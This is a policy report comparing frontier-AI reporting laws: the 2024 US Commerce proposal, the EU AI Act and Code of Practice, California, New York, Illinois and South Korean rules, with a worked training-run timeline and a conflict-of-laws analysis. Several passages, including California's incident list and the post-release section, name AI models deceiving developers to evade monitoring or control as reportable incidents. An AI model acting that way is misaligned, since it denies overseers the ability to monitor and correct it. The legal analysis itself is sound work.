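# National reporting rules for frontier AI training and their fit with allied standards

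## What a training report is and why it became an international question

Frontier AI reporting rules are laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to tell a government that they are about to train a new model, what their safety tests found, and what went wrong after release. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability. Few companies can afford to build one. These companies sell to customers around the world and often have staff, data centres and subsidiaries in several countries, so more than one government can claim a right to question them. Governments have mostly written their reporting rules alone, each with its own definitions and deadlines. They have also been working on common codes and technical standards for AI risk, and it is not clear whether the national rules fit with them.

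### Training runs and how to count them

A frontier AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. To set the weights, computers run the model on a piece of data, measure the error in its output, adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeat this for weeks or months. Each such process is called a training run. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, defined the term more broadly in the rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024), as any process by which a model "learns from data using computing power". This includes the later fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a usable product.

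Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, written as a power of ten. BIS specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, which is also the industry's habit, and from there a rough estimate is easy. Running a model on one token (a word or part of a word) takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, so two operations. Working out the adjustments takes about four more. For a model with N weights and D tokens of training data, that gives:

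training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 10^26 operations to train. Real cases are more complicated because many models use only some of their weights for each token. Two trade associations, SIIA in *RIN 0694-AJ55, Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) and CCIA in its comments (2024), pointed out to BIS that developers also count operations differently. Both wanted the agency to draw on the counting principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

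A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. A major advantage is that a developer can tell whether the duty applies before training begins. It has to reserve and pay for the chips in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute a run will take, whereas a model's capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. A high threshold also exempts start-ups and most universities. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds in 2024.

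Compute is a much weaker measure of danger. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, objected that some models trained with heavy compute could pose little threat while leaner, better-performing ones pose more, and it asked BIS to use performance as the trigger. Performance seems the right trigger for deciding whose test results a government should read, but it cannot trigger notice of a planned run because there is no performance to measure yet. A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as better training methods reach the same capability with fewer operations. Mozilla (2024) asked for a review every six months for this reason, and the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) backed compute only as an "interim and evolving threshold". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and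 colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to keep the power to replace the metric as well as the figure.

### Five things a government may ask for

A training report is information that a developer or cloud provider must give a government about a planned, current or finished training run. Rules on frontier AI often combine it with other demands, and it helps to distinguish five of them.

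- Notice of a run tells the government that a developer plans, is carrying out or has finished a training run above the threshold.
- Notice of a computing cluster gives the owner, location and power of a large group of linked machines. The owner may be a company that trains no models itself.
- Test results describe what the developer found when it looked for dangerous capabilities, usually by red-teaming, in which testers attack the model on purpose to find its flaws.
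- A published safety framework is the company's own written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
- An incident report notifies an authority that a model has caused, or nearly caused, a listed kind of harm or loss of control.

These differ widely in how secret they are and when they are due. A framework on a company's website is already open to every government, so handing it over can hardly break a secrecy law. The date and size of an unannounced training run are commercial secrets, and raw results from testing a model's bioweapons capabilities may themselves be dangerous. Incidents can happen at any time, so reports of them cannot be scheduled in advance. Bommasani and colleagues treat reporting of harm after release separately from rules on what a company must disclose about its models, because even well-designed safety policies will not prevent every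 bad outcome.

### The American proposal of 2024

In Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of weights that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts to make biological or chemical weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. The order also required reports from anyone who acquired or held a large computing cluster. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent selected companies a one-off survey on 26 January 2024 and published a proposal on 11 September to make the reporting permanent.

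An agency needs authority from Congress to make a demand like this. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute meant to ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. Section 705 of the Act lets the President require reports and records from any person, including for studies of US industry's capabilities. BIS said that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software would soon build frontier models into their products, so the government needed to know how many US companies were developing such models, how reliable the models were and how well the companies protected them.

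Critics called this a stretch. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that the Act is for emergencies. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, considers the objection legally weak because Congress has defined "national defense" broadly enough to include critical infrastructure. Bullock grants that the use was new, since the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off industry surveys, including one of the AI industry in 1994. The Center for AI Policy supported the rule but urged Congress to authorise it explicitly.

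The legal basis also matters internationally because BIS had to justify the reports by the needs of American defence, including the competitiveness of American industry. Other governments may want the same facts about a training run, but they do not share that purpose, and some of them compete with the United States.

A training run of more than 10^26 operations triggered the duty to report. So did acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and links between its machines faster than 300 gigabits per second. The definition includes link speed because machines that train one model together must exchange results constantly, which poorly connected chips cannot do well. The executive order had set the link threshold at 100 gigabits per second, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted, so the proposal covered fewer clusters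 than the order would have.

The thresholds for clusters and training runs are loosely consistent. A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical peak, would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) made this calculation and suggested that 10^19 operations per second might be a better threshold, since a cluster of that size would need roughly a quarter of a year. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which BIS left to a separate survey.

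Companies were to notify BIS by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, listing every triggering activity they planned for the next six months. A run planned half a year ahead would appear in two notices before it began. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

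The notice could be brief, but the questions covered much more. They had to address current and planned training, the ownership and protection of the weights, red-team results and other matters of safety or national security, and the text added that they "may not be limited to" these. Bullock read that phrase as an extremely broad power to gather information. That power would not have let BIS order a company to change anything, as the law firm Steptoe (2024) observed. Failure to comply could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced*. Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024) notes that the answers could inform later export controls on the models themselves, which gives foreign partners and customers a reason to care what an American company writes in them.

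The proposed rule applied to people and companies regardless of where their computers were. It covered US citizens and permanent residents, entities organised under US law "including foreign branches", and any individual located in the United States. Steptoe noted that the text does not mention subsidiaries and inferred that they were excluded. On that reading, an American company's London branch would have reported to the US government, but its British subsidiary would not. Mozilla raised a case that the proposal does not address, that of an American developer who contributes in spare time to an open-source project that later grows past the threshold, perhaps without knowing who started the project or where that person lives.

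### What the commenters wanted

Most of the argument was about workload. BIS had estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) replied that every report would require work from the infrastructure, modelling, red-teaming and sales forecasting teams as well as the lawyers, and it asked for annual reports only. CCIA asked for one or two reports a year and 60 days to answer questions. According to Bullock, Anthropic and OpenAI both filed comments, and neither objected to mandatory reporting as such.

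Safety groups wanted the rule to require more. The Future of Life Institute asked for raw red-team data, a national registry of large chip clusters, and notice within one week when a developer discovers an unforeseen dangerous capability. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended reports between the quarterly dates to catch sudden breakthroughs. The one-week notice and the extra reports would have moved the rule closer to incident reporting, which it otherwise lacked. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), from a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, called the plan valuable but pointed out a drafting error. BIS asked developers to report measures that "improve performance" on red-team tests, but a higher score on a test of bioweapons skill means the model is more dangerous.

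Foreign rules hardly came up. SIIA, which represents software and information companies, asked BIS to keep the requirements flexible for the sake of "alignment with international and foreign reporting requirements". It cited the code of practice under the EU's AI Act and the work of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and said that alignment would "reduce duplication for companies operating in multiple jurisdictions". It did not claim that an American report would break another country's law. CCIA, the Chamber, METR, Mozilla and the Center for Data Innovation did not discuss foreign reporting rules. The omission is weak evidence that no problem existed, because the European code was still being prepared and there was little for an American rule to conflict with.

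The proposal's confidentiality rules were a possible obstacle to cooperation. Under section 705, BIS may not publish or disclose what it collects unless the President finds that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. The trade associations asked for stricter confidentiality, including an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests. On a plain reading, those terms would have made it hard for BIS to pass a report to an allied regulator. METR asked for guidelines on how BIS would share reports internally and externally, and IAPS wanted criteria for passing safety-critical information to other bodies, but neither explained how a foreign government might qualify.

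### After the revocation

The Biden administration left office without publishing a final rule, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* records. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, and The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) formally reported the revocation to Congress. The reporting requirements stopped at once, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left section 705 unchanged, so the scheme ended because of a change in policy. The duties now in force come mainly from the European Union and American states, and a separate US proposal concerned the foreign customers of cloud companies. The quarterly system never ran, so nobody learned in practice whether it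 would have conflicted with other rules.

In one sense, a national rule like this one conflicts with allied standards if a company cannot obey all the rules at once. If one country wants notice of training runs above 10^26 operations and another wants it above 10^25, on different dates and forms, the company can comply by filing twice. This kind of conflict arises only when obeying one country's law means breaking another's, for instance because the second country forbids the company to hand over what the first demands. Lawyers can look for such cases by comparing the laws in pairs.

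Separate national rules may make a shared one less likely, even if every company complies with all of them. An agency that has built its forms, staff and databases around its own definitions has reasons to keep them, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that early choices in governance can lock in what follows. One country's rule could also make a shared one more likely by serving as a draft for others. The outcome depends on what governments do once they have their own rules to defend, so reading the statutes will not settle the question.

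## What developers must report today, and to whom

Three binding sets of reporting rules for frontier AI are in force in December 2026: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All five use training compute to determine which companies they cover, but only the EU requires notice of a training run. The others mainly require safety policies, risk assessments and incident reports. A company could train a very large model in California, for sale only in the United States, without telling any American authority that the run exists.

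### The European Union

The AI Act places its obligations for general-purpose AI models on the "provider", usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Models that can do only one thing are exceptions, so a speech transcription model is not considered general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations.

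The Act imposes heavier duties above 10^25. It presumes that a model above this threshold has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it classes the model as one "with systemic risk". The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met".

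In practice the second condition will usually apply first, because under the guidelines developers should estimate the total before pre-training (the main run, which gives a model its general abilities) and notify if the estimate is above the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep checking the total, even after release. The notice can be very brief, but it should give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the developer calculated it. The American proposal of 2024 would have required far more.

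A provider may argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The European Commission strongly advises providers who argue this to disclose the model's architecture, number of weights, training techniques and actual or forecast benchmark scores, which is much more than they would reveal by accepting the classification. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, and planned safeguards don't count in the provider's favour. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and it must publish a list of the models it considers to have such risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

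Providers keep most of the information the EU requires about a model and hand it over only on request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes technical documentation covering architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. The provider must keep this documentation up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Other duties apply without a request: providers must give separate documentation to companies that build products on the model, publish a summary of the training content and, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there before release.

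Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to the text of *Article 55* on activeMind.legal. The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, does. According to METR's comparison of the laws, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure; five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights; ten for a death; and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

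The Code also requires signatories to send the AI Office two documents that the Act does not name: a safety and security framework and, before releasing a model in the EU, a model report. The report describes the model's architecture and capabilities, the signatory's risk analysis, the involvement of outside evaluators and the safeguards. In it, the signatory must also justify why the remaining risk is acceptable. Signatories publish summaries of these documents only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

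OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code's safety and security chapter. Signing is optional in law, and Meta refused, but it is still bound by the Act and has to show compliance in some other way. According to Commission advice quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for laboratory staff, companies that don't sign should explain how their measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and may face more requests for information and for access to their models than signatories do.

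The duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An implementing regulation requires the Commission to tell the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply before it decides on a fine.

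### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws have a higher compute threshold and add a revenue test. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to, and the compute it "intends to use" counts toward the threshold. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

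A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, the law's term for a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

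With each new frontier model, the developer also publishes a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers publish only basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses.

Developers report much less to the government in private. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries can cover models the company has never announced. Every frontier developer, large or small, must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

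California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

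The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The authorities may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the list does not include foreign governments.

New York's legislature passed an earlier version of its law in 2025, then rewrote it to follow California's. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and a critical safety incident almost word for word. Developers must report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. This deadline is much shorter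 than California's.

That office also has powers that California's lacks. It can write further reporting rules, including rules on what developers must tell it after an incident. It may, at its discretion, pass reports to "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign regulator. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement that names its contacts and main owners, and it must renew the statement at least every two years.

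Legal commentators disagree on whether New York requires a more detailed framework than California. METR writes that it does, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two requirements identical. Both statutes list the same ten topics, but California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each one, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A company that writes one careful document will probably satisfy both statutes.

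Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when the governor signed SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* keeps the 72-hour deadline but requires the report to go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The disclosure statement is annual. From 2028 a large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report, and send the redacted copy to both authorities. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the required procedures but, as METR points out, does not have to judge whether the models are safe.

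The framework requirement in Illinois also does not begin until 2028. The Act sets no such delay for transparency reports or incident reports, so these requirements appear to begin in 2027. However, part of the transparency report is supposed to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois will not yet require.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national standard. This seems right for the definitions and the published documents. It is less true of incident reports, where a company must meet two deadlines and report to at least four offices, and of audits, which only Illinois requires.

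### South Korea, Washington and elsewhere

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 32, an operator of an AI system above a compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds tests for how advanced the technology is and how seriously the system could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights. The ministry decides how and when operators submit the results.

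The Korean Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Foreign companies above certain thresholds for revenue or Korean users must appoint a domestic representative. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), for violations such as ignoring a corrective order. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

The US federal government has no binding equivalent, only voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order provides for a review period of up to 30 days, the administration finalised a framework in August, and six companies joined an accord in September. A company that does not take part breaks no reporting law, and a later administration could drop the arrangements as easily as President Trump dropped the 2023 order.

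The UK also relies on agreement with developers, who give its AI Security Institute access to models for testing but have no statutory duty to report training runs. Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate problems and give guidance but cannot impose fines. China's 2023 measures on generative AI, by contrast, require companies to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator if they offer services to the public that could shape opinion. These duties apply regardless of how much compute was used to train the model.

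### The duties side by side

| Regime | Trigger | What the developer reports | Recipient | Deadline | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Over 10^25 operations, for a model on or intended for the EU market | Compute estimate; documentation on request; serious incidents; under the Code, a framework and model report | AI Office | Notice: 2 weeks. Incidents: 2 to 15 days under the Code. Model report: before release | Summary of training content; list of models; some summaries | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
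| California SB 53 | Over 10^26; most duties also need revenue over $500 million | Framework; transparency report; internal-use risk summaries; incidents | Office of Emergency Services; the public | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk. Summaries: quarterly. Transparency report: by release | Framework; transparency report; yearly anonymised incident data | $1 million per violation |
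| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As California | As California, plus a disclosure statement | Office in the Department of Financial Services; the public | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk. Otherwise much as California | As California, plus a list of developers | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | As California | As New York, plus an annual audit | Emergency management agency and attorney general; the public | As New York; audit report within 30 days of receipt | As New York, plus audit summary and redacted report | As New York |
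| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 or more, plus tests of advancement and risk | Results of risk management and incident monitoring | Minister of Science and ICT | Set by the ministry | No general duty to publish these results | 30 million won |
| US federal arrangements | The company's agreement | Material for government review | Federal government | Review of up to 30 days | No legal duty to publish | None |

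The EU's maximum penalty is far higher than the American ones. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the EU maximum is $600 million, while a first violation in New York costs at most $1 million. The American penalties apply per violation, but reaching the EU maximum would take about 200 further violations at $3 million each.

### Fine-tuning, distillation and revenue

The three states count operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer toward the threshold of 10^26. Reinforcement learning is further training based on scores for the model's outputs. If a developer stops its main run at 9.5 × 10^25 operations and then spends 6 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.01 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model. The European Commission reaches much the same result by treating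 everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run starts as part of the same model's life.

The rules differ more when another company modifies the model. Under the EU guidelines, that company normally becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an original model of 3 × 10^26 operations, that means more than 10^26, and very few companies would use that much compute on someone else's model. If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24. For this model, the threshold is then 30 times lower because the first developer kept its compute secret.

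The state laws set no such fraction. California and New York count the compute "the person has used, or intends to use", so a company that lightly adapts a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations doesn't seem to become a frontier developer. Illinois omits those words. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model with enough computing power, and the model's total includes the original training run. The Illinois law is probably still best read as exempting companies that make only small changes, but its wording gives them less protection.

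It is less clear whether the rules cover distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger one. This can transfer much of the larger model's skill with a fraction of the compute. The New York State Senate first considered a version of the RAISE Act that covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The final Act dropped that clause, and neither California nor Illinois has one. A student that a company trains from scratch with 10^24 operations therefore seems to fall below the state thresholds, even if it performs nearly as well as the 10^26-operation model whose outputs it was trained on. The European Commission lists distillation among the techniques a provider uses to develop a model, and treats the provider's later work as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a company's distilled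 version of its own model is more likely to stay covered in Europe.

The revenue test creates a gap in the American state laws. The EU has no minimum revenue for its frontier duties. In the American states, a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold little can train a model above 10^26 operations without having to publish a framework or send internal-use summaries. It must still report critical safety incidents, but the main civil penalty in all three statutes applies only to *large* frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to report breaks the law but does not face that penalty. The affiliates rule limits this gap because a start-up controlled by a large technology company must count its parent's revenue.

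### One training run from plan to release

Suppose a Californian company with more than $500 million in revenue plans its first model above 10^26 operations. Its chips, some of them in an EU data centre, together perform 5 × 10^19 operations per second, or about 4.3 × 10^24 a day, counting only operations used for training rather than the hardware's theoretical peak. The company intends to stop at 3 × 10^26 and to sell the model in Europe, Korea and the United States. It books the chips and finalises the plan on 4 January 2027, and starts training on 1 February.

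**By 18 January** the company must notify the European Commission. The notice would give the planned figure of 3.0 × 10^26 and explain how the company calculated it. The company has known since 4 January that the model will pass 10^25, so the two-week deadline falls before training begins. If it had made its first proper estimate on 1 February, the notice would be due on 15 February, when the run would already have reached 6 × 10^25.

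On 1 February the company becomes a frontier developer in California, because it has started a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. It doesn't have to tell the state that the run has started. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it must protect safety staff who report dangers to the authorities. It should have its framework ready. If it has engineers in New York or Illinois working on the model, it should file disclosure statements in those states now, because both states' laws cover development "in part" within the state.

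**On 3 February**, after about 2.3 days, the run passes 10^25 FLOP. If the developer has already notified the European Commission, it doesn't have to file anything new. The two-week deadline runs from the crossing only if the developer could not have foreseen it.

**On 24 February**, after about 23 days, the run passes 10^26. From that day the model is beyond doubt a frontier model under the state laws, which define one by the compute with which the developer *trained* it, in the past tense. California's definition of a developer also covers what a company intends to do, but its duty to report incidents applies to "frontier models". If the half-trained model causes a critical safety incident on 10 February, a lawyer could argue that the company doesn't have to report it yet, though a cautious company would report it anyway. The run also passes Korea's compute threshold on 24 February.

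**On 11 April**, after about 69 days, training stops. No authority requires the company to report this. If the company starts using the model internally, for instance to write code or do research, it must send California a summary every three months of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use, even if it never releases the model. In Europe, internal use need not count as putting a model on the market, but the European Commission does count it when it is essential to providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

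**At release** most of the paperwork falls due at once:

- In the EU, the company needs an authorised representative, documentation for the businesses that will build on the model and a public summary of its training content. If it signed the Code, it must also submit its model report before the model goes on the market.
- In California, New York and Illinois, it must publish its transparency report no later than the day of release. Its disclosure statements must be on file in New York and Illinois by then, and Illinois wants the risk summaries in machine-readable form.
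- In Korea, the company falls within the Act once the model affects the Korean market, and if the system meets the decree's other tests it must submit its risk-management results to the minister. It may also need a Korean representative.
- If it takes part in the voluntary federal arrangements, it should allow up to 30 days for the review.

The data centre in Europe does not change any of these dates. The AI Act's duties for providers depend on whether a model reaches the EU market, wherever the company and its machines are. If the company trained the whole model in the EU but sold and used it only in the United States, it would not have to notify the Commission, according to the Commission's reading of the Act. It would have to if it trained the model entirely in California and released it in France. The 2024 American proposal would instead have applied to American companies wherever they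 trained or sold their models.

After release, the incident rules apply side by side, and what counts as an incident came into dispute during 2026. Suppose a thief copies the model's weights and nobody is hurt. A company that signed the Code has five days to report such a serious breach to the AI Office. California, New York and Illinois count a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, so the company does not yet have to report it to them. If the model instead deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and this materially increases catastrophic risk, New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours and California within 15 days. The Code's deadlines depend on the resulting harm, so it is less clear that a deception that harmed nobody would start any of them.

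### Which differences are substantive

Many of the differences are only formal. The company can meet both the 15-day and 72-hour deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours, and it can send the same report to four American offices. All three state statutes call for reports that give the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened and whether it involved internal use, so one form would serve all three states. The European report needs more, including an analysis of root causes and the chain of events, but much of this could be added to the same file. One set of test results could likewise support the American transparency report and the European model report. Duplicates like these take staff time. A few states have also written clauses that would let them accept a federal rule in place of their own.

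The difference between the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the states' threshold of 10^26 is almost a formality for this developer, whose run passes both within a month. But a company that stops at 5 × 10^25 must give the EU a notice, risk assessments and incident reports, while it has no obligations to the three states. Redesigning the forms would not change that, because the legislatures chose to regulate different groups of companies.

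California relies mainly on public disclosure, while the EU has developers give its regulator a fuller account than the public gets. In California, a large company must publish its framework and risk summaries, with redactions for trade secrets and security, and the state receives little else until something goes wrong. A European official may therefore hold an unpublished model report when California officials have no equivalent. American officials who wanted that report would have to ask the company or the AI Office, and the state laws don't entitle them to it.

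The EU's Code and the American state laws both cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Code also covers harmful manipulation, which is absent from the state laws according to METR's comparison, and the EU's list of reportable harms includes damage to fundamental rights. A company that tested only for the risks in the state laws would need to run more tests to complete its European report. Illinois also requires an outside audit, which a company cannot replace with a form filed in another state.

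The largest difference is advance notice of training. The EU will know about this run before it starts, while California, where the company has its headquarters, may first learn of the model from an internal-use summary or from the public transparency report on the day of release. California cannot close this gap by changing a deadline, because it does not require developers to give notice before training.

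## When one country demands a report that another forbids

The Californian company in that example can obey every rule it faces by sending more documents to more offices. Lawyers worry about cases in which sending more documents would not be enough to comply. People loosely use "conflict" for four different relations between two reporting rules, and separating them helps in judging how common these cases are.

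- Duplication means that two rules demand the same information. A company can send one incident report to both California and New York.
- Divergence means that two rules demand different things and a company can supply both. Only the EU's Code of Practice asks for a root-cause analysis, for example.
- A gap is something that both governments might want to know and neither rule covers. One example is advance notice of a model trained in California for sale only in the United States.
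- A true conflict exists when obeying one country's law means breaking another's. It would arise if the European Commission ordered an American developer to let its officials test a model while a US order barred foreign officials from using it.

Companies complain about duplication and divergence because they take up staff time. Gaps don't burden companies, so few will lobby to close them. In a true conflict, a company must choose which law to break unless one of the governments waives or changes its rule.

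### What American courts count as a conflict

The strict definition of a true conflict comes from *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993). Nineteen state attorneys general accused reinsurers, which sell insurance to insurers, of conspiring to deny cover for certain environmental policies in the United States. The reinsurers, which worked mainly in London, replied that British law allowed them to coordinate. The Supreme Court rejected that defence by five votes to four.

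Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*, by a former law clerk who worked on the case, explains the reasoning. American courts sometimes hold back out of "comity", or respect for another country's law. The majority saw no need to decide when courts should do this, because British law permitted the reinsurers to coordinate but did not require it, so they could have obeyed both countries' laws by not coordinating.

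This test is hard to meet for AI reports. There is a conflict only if one country demands notice of a training run and another country's law forbids giving it. If the second country merely lets companies keep their runs secret, there is no conflict, even if its government dislikes the demand.

Justice Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, wanted to weigh several factors, including where the conduct took place, who the defendants were and how strong each country's interest in regulating it was. He thought they clearly favoured Britain. The Transnational Litigation Blog observes that he quoted the parts of the factors that supported this view and left out the parts about effects in the United States. This is a fair example of the main objection to balancing tests, that a company can't predict the result. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, endorsed this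 kind of balancing in 1987 but dropped it in 2018.

Courts still balance the two countries' interests in disputes over documents, which are closer to reporting. After a light aircraft crashed in Iowa in 1980, the injured sued its makers, two companies owned by the French state. The companies argued that French criminal law forbade them to hand over documents held in France except through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on gathering evidence abroad. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the treaty procedure was optional. It told trial judges to consider the facts of each case, the interests of both countries and the chance that the treaty procedure would work.

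The law firm Finnegan lists five factors from the opinion that judges usually apply: how important the information is to the case, how specific the request is, whether the information originated in the United States, whether there is another way to get it, and how much refusal would harm important interests. For the last factor, judges also consider how much compliance would harm the other country.

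A request for the compute used in one named training run would do well on most of these factors. The open-ended questions in the 2024 BIS proposal would do worse on specificity.

*Hartford* is about whether a conflict exists, and *Aérospatiale* is about what a judge should do when foreign law blocks a document request. Judges applying the five factors have ordered parties to hand over trade secrets protected by Swedish law and a criminal file protected by Spanish law, so a company that proves a true conflict may still be ordered to comply.

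American law offers companies in this position a narrow excuse called foreign state compulsion. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog, a company must show that it would probably suffer severe sanctions under the foreign law and that it tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. A developer would be wise to ask the foreign government for permission to report before refusing to file. None of this binds a European court or the Commission, and neither case concerned a regulator's routine reporting rule, but the two cases are still the most developed guide to how a judge might think about such a rule.

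### Three claims on the same training run

A country may claim authority over a training run because the company or person responsible is one of its nationals, because the computers are on its territory, or because the model is sold or has effects there. The 2024 BIS proposal relied mainly on nationality, while the EU and South Korea rely on sales or effects in their markets. International law accepts all of these grounds, so overlapping claims are normal and do not show that any government has overreached.

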